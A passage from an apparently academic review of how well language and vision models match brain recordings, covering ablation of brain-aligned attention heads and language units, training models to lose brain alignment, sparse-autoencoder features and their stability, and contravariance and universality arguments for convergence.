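The EEG signal isn't a pure measure of reasoning either, because it follows eye movements and can reflect what people were looking at, how much attention they paid and how hard they found a pattern. A head could match any of these. The group average also gives more weight to people with more usable recordings. Pinier and colleagues point out that other electrodes, time windows or methods such as fMRI might have selected different heads.

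The study also used RSA with no fitted weights, so a head with the right features in the wrong proportions would score badly here but could score well on Brain-Score, which does fit weights. The results therefore don't show that regression-based scores would be equally bad at finding important heads. I expect regression to make the problem worse, because it can find a match in heads where the relevant features are weak, but these data can't confirm that.

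Finally, the study used only one task with eight patterns, and not all the models were good at it. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B was right only 25% of the time before the researchers removed anything, so it had little ability to lose.

### Heads that look where people look

Pinier and colleagues examined the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best matched the brain. Seven attended mainly to repeated symbols and nine to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. The researchers turned these two attention patterns into templates and ranked the heads of every model by how well they fit each one.

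In all 17 models, the attention of the strongest novelty heads correlated with how long people had looked at each icon, with an average correlation of 0.37. But Llama-3.1-70B still scored 63.5% after losing 800 novelty heads, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that the models solve the task as people do, by picking out the odd symbol. Novelty heads were also less important than random ones on seven of eight further tests, including finding a fact in a long text.

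The match with gaze has a simpler explanation. In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol is also the answer, and the agreement came mostly from those five, so people may look at the symbol because they are about to choose it rather than because it is unusual. A head can attend to a symbol and do nothing with it because its attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when its output has little effect. Novelty heads made up 47% of all heads in an average model, and they were no more common among the heads that best matched the brain than among the rest.

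Removing 130 of the repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. A classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads on every trial, so the model still had the information but had become worse at using it. The repetition heads therefore apparently weren't supplying the model's representation of the pattern, even though they tended to have high concept scores.

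### Units chosen with a neuroscience localiser

By contrast, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, found units that both match the brain and are essential to the model. They borrowed a localiser, a short test that neuroscientists use to find a particular functional area in each person's brain. To find the language network, researchers scan a person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the parts of the brain that respond more to the sentences.

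AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve words long, and selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, they chose from 131,072 units. They then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models.

Removing 0.125%, or about 164 units in that example, clearly lowered performance on three sets of language tests. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. With 1% of the language units gone, the models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", but it completed the sentence correctly when randomly chosen units were removed instead.

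The language units also predicted fMRI responses in the human language network better than random units, at least when the mapping used few units. Their responses to scrambled sentences and sentences with invented words ranked in the same order as the brain's.

This is consistent with the attention-head result, because the researchers chose units that respond selectively to sentences and only afterwards measured how well they matched the brain. A unit that responds to sentences is likely to predict a brain area that does the same, and it is also likely to matter for language tests. Both findings could follow from this selectivity, in which case the brain match would not help us find important units once we knew how selective they were. To test this, researchers could compare the damage from removing language units that predict the brain well with the damage from removing equally selective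 units that predict it badly.

It is also unclear how specific the damage is. Units that prefer sentences have larger activations for them, so setting these units to zero may disturb the model more than doing the same to typical random units. People with damage to the language network can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs, but a language model without its language units can't do any task given in words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. The units may therefore be closer to a general input stage than to a specialised language system.

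The method was less successful for other abilities. The researchers used localisers for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and again removed the top 1% of units. Removing the reasoning units hurt performance more on harder mathematics problems in only three of ten models, and the theory-of-mind units showed signs of specialisation in four. The human brain has a well-documented network for each ability, but a model does not necessarily have a counterpart.

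### Training a model to match the brain less

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used further training to remove the models' match to the brain, rather than removing units. They trained three small language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with two outputs each. One continued the model's usual task of predicting words. The other predicted fMRI recordings of people reading the same text, either a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. The training made the second output predict the recordings as accurately as possible, while changing the rest of the model to make that prediction harder.

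For comparison, the researchers put other copies of the models through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order. The shuffled recordings had no consistent relationship to the text, so these copies kept their match to the brain. The researchers compared only pairs of models in which the brain match clearly differed and the ability to predict words did not. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants' recordings produced such a pair.

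The researchers tested each pair on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the models that had kept their brain match had the better score significantly more often. The result was clear for BERT and Llama, borderline for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and inconsistent for GPT-2 on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match. Averaged over all the models, the difference was not significant in any single area of language.

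Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. I think the experiment supports a narrower claim, because the training removes whatever information helps predict the recordings, and much of that is ordinary information about word meaning, as the section on confounds explained. A model that loses this information will do worse on tests of meaning, whether or not its representations resemble the brain's in any other way.

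The tests also measured what researchers could read out of the models, because for each dataset they trained a small classifier on the model's representations, which is another form of probing. So the experiment shows that information about the brain and information about language overlap, but it is weaker evidence about which information the model uses. The models did only one task on their own, predicting words, and their performance did not decline significantly. If anything, this suggests that the models could do without the lost information, although the training explicitly protected word prediction and the test could have missed a small decline.

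The shuffled control may not be perfect either. Training against a signal the model can't predict doesn't push it in a consistent direction, but training against real recordings does, so the misaligned models may have changed more than the controls. Removing something equally predictable but unrelated to the brain would be a useful extra control.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the brain *better*, and these beat the shuffled controls in every setting, which is harder to explain as general damage. But the original models, with no extra training, still did better than the brain-trained ones in some settings.

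### Driving the brain with pictures and sentences

Some experiments use a network to control brain activity, which sounds like the strongest evidence that the two work alike. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes how these *closed-loop* experiments work. Researchers fit a mapping from a network to recorded neurons, use it to create pictures that should make a neuron fire strongly, show the pictures to the animal, and check whether the neuron responds as predicted.

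Bashivan and colleagues did this in 2019 for V4 in macaques. According to Pham and colleagues, the synthetic patterns raised firing to 39% above the highest rate produced by natural pictures. Ren and Bashivan report that the mapping used AlexNet's activations.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted a linear mapping from one layer of GPT2-XL to the average response of the language network. The mapping predicted responses to new sentences with a correlation of 0.38, compared with a noise ceiling of 0.56. The researchers then searched about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

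In three new people, sentences chosen to drive the network produced a response 85.7% higher than ordinary sentences did, and sentences chosen to suppress it produced a response 97.5% lower. One sentence chosen to drive it was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one chosen to suppress it was "We were sitting on the couch". When four more people read the sentences in blocks of one type, the differences were smaller, at 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower.

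This is a demanding test of the mapping because it uses unusual stimuli, which make some confounds less likely, and people whose data weren't used in the fitting. But the experimenters intervened on the brain, by choosing what people read, and changed nothing inside GPT2-XL, so the result can't show which of its parts GPT2-XL computes with.

The mapping picks out a single direction in one layer of GPT2-XL. Tuckute and colleagues found that the language network's response depends largely on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence is. A model that predicts the next word could easily encode both, and it may or may not use this direction for its predictions. Researchers could test this by removing the direction from GPT2-XL's activations and measuring whether its predictions get worse than when they remove other directions of similar variance in the same layer.

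## Can brain recordings help identify individual features inside a language model?

A layer of a language model may encode thousands of features, and a high neural predictivity score doesn't show which of them predicted the recordings. Some researchers now split a layer's activations into separate features and use those to predict the recordings. If this works, it could link a single feature to a particular part of the brain.

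### Fitting more features than units

Some units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. This is possible because most features are absent from any given piece of text.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and has to encode four topics. Unit 1 outputs 1 for food and −1 for money, and unit 2 outputs 1 for music and −1 for weather. A sentence about food produces (1, 0) and one about the weather produces (0, −1), so two units can distinguish four topics. But a sentence about the price of food produces (0, 0), as if it were about neither food nor money. The arrangement works only if topics that share a unit rarely occur together.

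A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, the encoder can recover all four topics by taking the positive and negative parts of each unit separately. Training finds the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

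$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. TopK autoencoders instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Without any sparsity constraint, the autoencoder could reconstruct the layer perfectly using features as mixed as the original units.

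The features have no labels when training ends. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

### Does separating features improve the match?

Separating features can make a neural predictivity score higher as well as easier to interpret. Suppose a voxel responds only to food. Over four sentences, one on each topic, the separated food feature accounts for all of the voxel's variance. The best weighted sum of the two units accounts for 67%, because a weight that raises the prediction for food also lowers it for money.

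In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) studied this effect in image-recognition networks. They first showed how superposition lowers one-to-one measures of alignment. A unit that encodes one of $n$ uncorrelated features has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt n$ with a unit that mixes all $n$ equally, or 0.58 when $n = 3$.

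The researchers then trained toy models to compress 64 features, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units. Two copies of a model with different random starting weights mixed their shared features differently. When the researchers replaced each copy's units with sparse features, the soft-matching score between copies rose sharply for models with 16 or 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two copies had kept different features.

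Results for real networks were also mixed. The researchers compared pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of vision transformers, again with different starting weights. Separating features improved soft matching scores in the deeper layers of both types but lowered them in the middle layers of ResNet-50. Linear regression scores generally improved when the researchers separated only the predicting network's features. Separating both networks' features usually lowered the scores, which they think happens because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

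They also predicted fMRI responses from four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. For the first person, ResNet-50's sparse features predicted responses in high-level visual cortex 13.9% better than its units did, and the transformer's sparse features predicted them 3.5% better than its units did. The results were similar for the other three people.

Longon and colleagues couldn't confirm that separating the features caused these gains. The autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear, so a mapping from its outputs can fit responses that no weighted sum of the network's units can. The autoencoder might be creating new features that help the mapping instead of recovering ones the network already had.

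### Which kinds of feature predict a person listening to stories?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied the method to language in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. They trained sparse autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL (about 16,000 features per layer) and Llama-3.1-8B (about 33,000). The brain data were fMRI recordings of eight people listening to 27 stories, about six hours per person.

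GPT-4 classified each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other, based on the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated the feature most, with some context. Lexical features respond to surface form, such as words ending in "-ment". Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. The paper gives two figures for the share of GPT-4's semantic labels they changed, 11% and 18%.

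Middle layers of language models usually predict the brain best, and in GPT-2 XL the peak was around layer 24. Semantic features were also most common there, at 41% of the total, compared with 8% in the first layer. The table gives the average correlation with language areas for different sets of layer 24's features, with its square as the share of variance:

| Features used for prediction | Correlation | Variance explained |
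|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 9.2% |
| Semantic | 0.285 | 8.1% |
| Random set of the same size | 0.198 | 3.9% |
| All except semantic | 0.189 | 3.6% |
| Syntactic | 0.127 | 1.6% |
| Related to prediction | 0.087 | 0.8% |
| Lexical | 0.019 | 0.0% |

Semantic features alone reached 94% of the full feature set's correlation with the recordings, compared with 65% for a random set of the same size. Even the full set explained only 9% of the variance in the recordings. Guo and colleagues report raw correlations, so we can't tell how much of the other 91% is noise.

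They also replaced the semantic features with their average values and measured how much worse the brain predictions became. They call this activation patching, but it shows which features the mapping needs, whereas the experiments in the previous section tested the effect on the language model's own output. The reported drop in explained variance, 0.14, is larger than the 0.092 originally explained, which is possible only if the new predictions were worse than always guessing the average response. The drop in correlation after refitting the mapping, from 0.304 to 0.194, is easier to interpret.

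The main experiment compared the features with known maps of the cortex. Guo and colleagues divided the semantic features into five groups: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places. They used three earlier lines of brain research to predict which of five brain regions each group should match best, choosing 10 of the 25 possible pairings. Seven pairings were statistically significant, and six of those were among the ten predicted. An overlap that large would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time.

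The rank correlation between the predicted and observed patterns was 0.72, where perfectly separating predicted from unpredicted pairings would give 0.85. The correlation was only 0.31 for ratings of individual words on properties such as concreteness and emotion, and 0.38 for principal components of the model's activations. So the sparse features captured information about how meaning is laid out in the cortex that these simpler descriptions did not.

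This is the study's best evidence, but it is reported inconsistently. The researchers required two earlier sources for each predicted pairing, yet they list only one for the match between events and inferior frontal cortex. They also name eight pairings when describing the seven significant ones. The effects are small, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.14 for a group of features in a region, which explain at most 2% of the variance.

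### Choosing features voxel by voxel

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) looked at individual features instead of broad categories. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-field fMRI scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and used existing sparse autoencoders to separate the layer 12 activations into features.

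One of these was a Matryoshka autoencoder, which arranges 32,768 features in nested groups. The first 128 features must roughly reconstruct the input on their own, and each later group adds finer detail. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over the tokens in a sentence, then used lasso regression to select an average of 18 features for each voxel. They also included the sentence's surprisal as a predictor in every mapping. Surprisal is higher when the language model assigns lower probability to the sentence's words.

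The first test of the method used voxels that earlier work had described. For 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, the mapping included a scenery feature with a negative weight in 156 cases and an emotion feature with a positive weight in 144. For voxels that respond more to sentences that are hard to process, surprisal alone predicted the responses as well as the full set did.

The researchers then examined voxels that the earlier descriptions didn't fit. Thirty-two of these voxels shared a set of ten features, including ones for people, emotions and pronouns. In a wider search, the researchers found more voxels with this profile in five of the eight participants, and 80% of these were in an area associated with reasoning about other people's beliefs. They hadn't used anatomy to choose the voxels, so the location supports their description of what the voxels respond to.

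Across the language network, the mappings used 828 features at least once but relied most on the 128 general ones, which predicted the recordings better than all the others combined. This may partly be because voxels are too coarse to register finer features.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that sparse features predict brain recordings about as well as the units they came from. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.304 for the features and 0.310 for the units. Both studies also linked features for emotions, people and places to different patterns of brain activity.

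The two studies give different impressions of how much meaning matters compared with difficulty. In Guo and colleagues' study, features related to prediction added little and lexical features added nothing. Lepori and colleagues found that surprisal predicted brain responses well on its own in frontal language areas, and that two of the most common features tracked the number of tokens in a sentence. Different definitions may partly explain this, because Guo and colleagues' prediction features track the model's uncertainty about the next word, whereas surprisal depends on which word actually comes next.

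The studies also seem to disagree about whether language areas differ in the features they match. In Lepori and colleagues' study, features chosen for one voxel predicted voxels in other regions almost as well (0.50) as voxels in the same region (0.51). But this test kept only the sign of each feature's weight and refitted its size. Regions could therefore share the same features but respond to them with different strengths, as Guo and colleagues' maps suggest. Lepori and colleagues also left out two of the five regions in those maps.

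### What do the recordings add about the model?

In both studies, the labels came from the model. The emotion feature got its label from the text that activates it, and the researchers used that label to describe voxels. This can reveal something new about the brain, but not about the feature. Lepori and colleagues say that whether a sparse feature has any causal role in the model doesn't matter for their purposes, because they only need interpretable predictors.

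Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the outside world until researchers test it there. Likewise, a claim about a model that is based on evidence from the brain is only a hypothesis until researchers test it in the model.

Gemma's feature 44 is an example of how brain recordings could lead someone to mislabel a feature. It activates on the first token of a text and was one of the two features that the mappings for the language network used most. If its activation is 12 on the first token and zero afterwards, its average is 1.5 for a sentence of eight tokens and 1 for a sentence of twelve. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained rarer words, which Gemma splits into pieces. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this is why the feature helps to predict brain activity. Someone who labelled feature 44 from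 the recordings might therefore wrongly call it a detector of common words.

### Could brain data validate a feature?

Brain recordings might still help us decide whether a feature is genuine or an accident of how the autoencoder divided up the activations. They would be an independent check because they are collected separately from the autoencoder. This would work only if well-separated features predicted the recordings better than mixed ones.

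In the language studies, brain recordings mostly didn't help identify individual features. Gemma's units should be a poor set of features because they mix several things together, yet they predicted brain activity as well as the Matryoshka features did. The lasso also selected about as many units as Matryoshka features for each voxel. The gains that Longon and colleagues found in vision are more encouraging. Matryoshka features also predicted voxels better than features from a more standard autoencoder, which earlier work had found less interpretable. This suggests that recordings may help researchers choose between autoencoders, even if they can't confirm a particular feature.

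Regression makes it hard to infer from an autoencoder's good score that its individual features are genuine. Suppose one autoencoder finds separate features for emotions and people, while another finds their sum and their difference. Least squares gives both the same score, as it did for models A and B in the section on scoring. Lasso can tell them apart, but it may give the wrong one a higher score. If a voxel contains some neurons that respond to emotions and others that respond to people, its total response could match the sum best, and lasso would favour the autoencoder that failed to separate them.

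The cortical maps aren't sensitive enough to check individual labels either. To test the effect of labelling errors, Guo and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels. The correlation with the predicted pattern fell from 0.72 to 0.58 but was still significant. This is reassuring for a claim about thousands of features together, but it also means the correlation can be significant even when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

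A second language model, Claude 3 Opus, agreed closely with GPT-4 about which features were semantic, but the two models may make the same mistakes. A plausible label is also weak evidence, because earlier researchers found that sparse autoencoders could produce features with plausible labels even when trained on a transformer with random weights. Repeating the cortical-map test on such a transformer would show how much of the match depends on what GPT-2 XL learned.

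About two-thirds of the Matryoshka features didn't activate on any of the 200 sentences, so the recordings couldn't provide evidence for or against them.

Even for features that do activate, the choice of features for a single voxel is unreliable. Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two halves and repeated the analysis on each half for abstract and concrete voxels. The features chosen most often overall were similar in both halves, but for an average voxel, only about a fifth to a quarter of the features chosen in either half were chosen in both.

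### Features that change with the random seed

Another problem with sparse autoencoders is that retraining one can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

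Of the 131,000 features learned for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared by both autoencoders. Of the about 33,000 learned for Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, 42% were shared. Features without a counterpart can still have convincing labels. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted well which passages would activate it, but its closest match in the second autoencoder was largely unrelated.

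Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, a much higher estimate than the one for Llama, possibly because the model and autoencoder were smaller. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The stable ones carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word, while the unstable ones were more often about word fragments or punctuation.

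The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't simply noise. The autoencoders seem to have divided roughly the same region into different features.

Guo and colleagues trained their autoencoders with three random seeds, and their overall brain results barely changed. We would expect that even if many individual features had changed, because regression can get the same predictions from different divisions of the same region. Their features may well be reproducible, since they used a type of autoencoder that Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK, but the overall scores can't show this. Lepori and colleagues used existing autoencoders and didn't test other training runs.

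To test whether brain recordings help find reproducible features, researchers could train many autoencoders on the same layer, use the recordings to choose features from one autoencoder, and measure how often those features reappear in the others. They would need to compare the chosen features with others that activate equally often, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features tend to activate more frequently. If the chosen features reappeared more often, the recordings would provide information about the model that activation frequencies don't.

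## Does solving the same task lead brains and networks to the same representations?

Researchers who use neural predictivity to study AI models usually infer that if a network predicts a brain area's responses, the two have similar representations. Confounds and flexible mappings can make this inference fail in particular cases. Many researchers still expect it to hold in general, because they think a brain and a network that solve the same hard problem will develop much the same features. Whether they are right depends on how many different solutions the problem has.

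### Evidence without proof

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object that the inference is a logical mistake. It goes like this:

- If a model does what the brain does, it will predict the brain's responses.
- This model predicts the brain's responses.
- Therefore, this model does what the brain does.

The conclusion doesn't follow. According to the University of Basel (2021) abstract for a talk on the paper, the argument looks valid but affirms the consequent, which means it treats "if P, then Q" as though it were "if Q, then P". Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, since someone may have washed the street.

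Guest and Martin point out that researchers in these fields already accept that different mechanisms can perform the same function. For example, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time. They would prefer researchers to start with a mechanism they believe the brain uses, build it into a model, and test the model's predictions. VOneNets, which have known properties of V1 built in, come close to this.

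Their objection rules out proof, but a high score can still be evidence. Let $F$ mean that a network shares a brain area's features and $S$ that it gets a high score. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $F$ once we have seen the score:

$$P(F\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(S\mid F)\,P(F)+P(S\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}$$

Say that a network with the right features gets a high score with probability 0.9. The table shows what we should believe after seeing a high score, using invented numbers for the rest:

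| Belief in shared features before the score | Probability of a high score without shared features | Belief after the score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 50% |

A high score is strong evidence that a network has the right features if networks with the wrong features rarely score well, but weak evidence if they often do. More scores help only if they are independent. Three independent results of the weaker kind would raise a probability of 50% to 77%, but three scores from the same pictures and recordings share the same confounds.

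The dispute is mostly about the probability in the middle column. The recovery tests described earlier suggest that it can be high, at least when the goal is to tell architectures apart, but defenders of the inference think it is low.

### How surprising is an accurate prediction?

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) defend the inference with the "no-miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. The argument is that scientific theories must be at least roughly true, because otherwise their success at making difficult predictions would be a miracle. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that philosophers still dispute this argument, but they take from it the idea that we should trust a model more when its predictions were hard to get right.

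Their example is the discovery of the structure of DNA. Scientists knew enough about X-ray photographs to say that Watson and Crick's model, if correct, would very likely produce a particular pattern of light and dark spots, and that a very different structure would be unlikely to produce it. These two judgments correspond to the 0.9 and 0.1 in the table, and both were necessary.

For the visual system, Cao and Yamins support the second judgment by listing predictors that matched neural responses less well than the corresponding layer of a trained network did. These included untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to other brain areas, neurons from other brain areas, and hypothetical predictors given the correct category of each picture. They argue that some of these should have done as well as the trained layer if IT were easy to predict.

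These comparisons show that a poor or arbitrary model is unlikely to predict IT well. The more serious alternative is a network that recognises objects accurately using different features, such as texture, but none of the listed models was known to do this. To bring the probability down to 0.1, we would also need to know that such networks are rare.

### Do hard tasks have few solutions?

Cao and Yamins offer a reason to expect brains and networks that solve the same task to have similar representations. Their contravariance principle states that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can solve it. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. For example, far fewer networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories than could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, so any two networks that can sort the photographs are more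 likely to be alike.

They compare this with the evolution of fins in several unrelated lineages. The fins are similar in the ways that matter for swimming and differ in others. Likewise, they expect two systems that solve a hard task to be similar in functionally relevant ways, but they do not claim that any task has a unique solution.

Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. Adding requirements can never increase the number of systems that meet them, but many may remain. If a harder task cuts a trillion possible networks down to a billion, those billion could still be very different from one another.

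The principle also applies only if the task shaped the brain area. An area's structure might instead come from the animal's ancestry or from how brains grow, even though other structures would have worked just as well. Cao and Yamins say that in such cases we shouldn't expect networks trained on the task to resemble the brain.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into a set of theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear mapping turns one layer's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if each unit in one layer matches a single unit in the other. Models A and B in the section on scoring are weakly but not strongly aligned, because B's units mix the face and the chair. After negative activations were set to zero, the two models were no longer even weakly aligned.

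Their first theorem generalises this. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then any unit whose nonlinearity affects the result must have a match in the other network, because otherwise the nonlinear step would have pushed the two networks apart. The share of units with a match is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of such nonlinear units with which a network of that design can solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 600, at least 60% of them have a match. A harder task has a larger $m$, which makes $m$ a measure of difficulty.

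The second theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what others do, the alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time. This holds for all but a vanishingly small fraction of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, similarity between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable".

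### Do real networks and brains meet the conditions?

Nobody has measured $m$ for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi expect $m$ to be a substantial fraction of the layer's width, because layers are fairly narrow for the variety of pictures or text they handle, and because language models keep improving as they get larger.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that a network can use most of its units even when the task requires only a few, so we can't infer $m$ from how many units a network uses. They started with one of the recurrent memory networks described earlier, which had 64 units. Removing units immediately caused errors, as though the task needed almost all of them. They then changed the network's weights so that as many units as possible could be removed, while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The new version worked perfectly with 11 units. If the theorem extends to recurrent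 networks, as Yamins and Nayebi think it probably does, it guarantees a match for at most 11 of the 64 units, or 17%. The contravariance principle predicts a small $m$ here because the task is easy.

The theorems also have versions for approximately aligned networks, but the guarantee can weaken quickly with depth. In the second theorem's version, the bound multiplies the squared error at the last layer by the square of a constant for each layer the alignment must pass through. Yamins and Nayebi did not calculate these constants. If each were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million, and the bound would be useful only if the last layers matched almost perfectly.

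The theorem's starting assumption may not hold for brains. Two classifiers trained on the same categories may have nearly equivalent last layers, but a monkey's brain doesn't produce scores for a thousand ImageNet categories, and it also has to guide movement, store memories and recognise other monkeys. We would first have to show that some stage of the brain is linearly equivalent to a late layer of the network, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to explain.

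### Convergence between networks

Interpretability researchers have a similar idea, the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and combine them in similar ways. If it is true, researchers who understand a feature in one model can expect to find it in others. The standard example is the Gabor-like filters in the first layer of image classifiers such as AlexNet, which resemble the filters neuroscientists had already used to model V1.

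Later layers and language models show a more mixed pattern, according to the studies that Yamins and Nayebi review. In an early comparison of separately trained image networks, some features matched one to one, while others matched only as groups that covered the same part of the activation space. Language models with different architectures can have similar layers overall even when their individual units differ. Across several dozen openly available language models, layers at the same relative depth tended to represent the same inputs as similar to one another.

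In 2024, Huh and colleagues extended the idea to networks trained on different tasks. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models become more alike as they grow and their tasks get harder, because they all approach a representation of the same underlying reality. For each picture, their main measure finds the ten nearest neighbours in each of two networks and calculates the fraction that the networks share. They found more agreement between image models and language models than the models' training data or design would obviously explain. Yamins and Nayebi note that this agreement is much weaker than the agreement between two solutions to the same task.

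If the structure of the world makes networks and brains similar, the features that networks share with each other should also be the ones they share with brains. Chen and Bonner tested this in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), using image networks with varied designs and training tasks. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the ones that best matched human fMRI responses. Reducing a network's representation to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its RSA match with the brain.

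This is good evidence that networks and brains share something that doesn't depend on a particular architecture. But a network layer can have hundreds of dimensions. If fewer than ten are enough for the match, the others could be quite different from anything in the brain with little effect on the RSA score.

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini and colleagues selected some sentences and pictures that different models represent alike and others that they represent differently. The models matched brain responses better for the inputs they represented alike, as we would expect if brains and models had converged on similar representations. This result also means a benchmark's choice of sentences or pictures can make convergence look stronger or weaker.

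### What happens when researchers train the networks themselves

Most studies of convergence compare networks released by others, which differ in many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. They used a linear mapping to compare the versions with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

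During training, the average correlation between the largest version, which has seven billion parameters, and the fMRI responses rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The average covers many voxels that respond little to pictures, and the best voxel reached about 0.45. The match with early visual areas developed first, while the match with parts of prefrontal cortex took much longer. Regions farther from V1 generally needed more training to reach half their final score, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and training needed.

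Size had a consistent but small effect. The largest of four versions trained on the same pictures had about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, and its average correlation was 0.107, compared with 0.096 for the smallest. Most of the gain was in higher-level areas. Linsley and colleagues instead found a decline among accurate image classifiers, but they compared networks trained for different purposes with recordings from monkey neurons, which can register details that fMRI blurs.

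The most informative comparison varied only the training images. Three networks with the same architecture each trained on ten million images, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. Training improved the brain match in all three, so networks can learn some of the same features from pictures of very different things, or at least features that predict the same brain responses. But the network trained on everyday photographs matched the brain significantly better than the other two, even in V1.

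All three had the same training objective, so the objective alone did not determine how well they matched. The result fits the Platonic hypothesis only if "the world" means the part that the system has seen. The result also suggests that an AI model trained on unusual data, such as protein sequences or radar images, may share fewer features with people than one trained on photographs.

Raugel and colleagues point out that they tested only one family of models and that fMRI and MEG are coarse. Their score also can't distinguish shared features from the alternatives discussed earlier. For instance, longer training and larger model size could both increase a layer's dimensionality, which might account for part of the improvement.

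### The same output from different representations

Even if trained networks tend to form similar representations, the task may not be the reason. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows mathematically that two networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps can compute the same output from different internal representations, or different outputs from similar ones.

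A small example shows how. Let $x$ be 1 if a picture contains a face and 0 otherwise, and let $z$ be the brightness of the background. Two networks each have two hidden units, and each adds its units together to get the output:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | $x/2$ | $x/2$ | $x$ |
| Network Q | $x/2+z$ | $x/2-z$ | $x$ |

Both networks detect faces perfectly. If a neuron's firing rate equals the brightness $z$, and brightness is unrelated to whether a face is present, a linear mapping from P can't predict the neuron. A linear mapping from Q predicts it perfectly, because half the difference between Q's two units is $z$. Unlike the watermark unit in the earlier example, both units in Q contribute to the output. Their brightness information cancels out when they are combined, but silencing either unit would disrupt the output.

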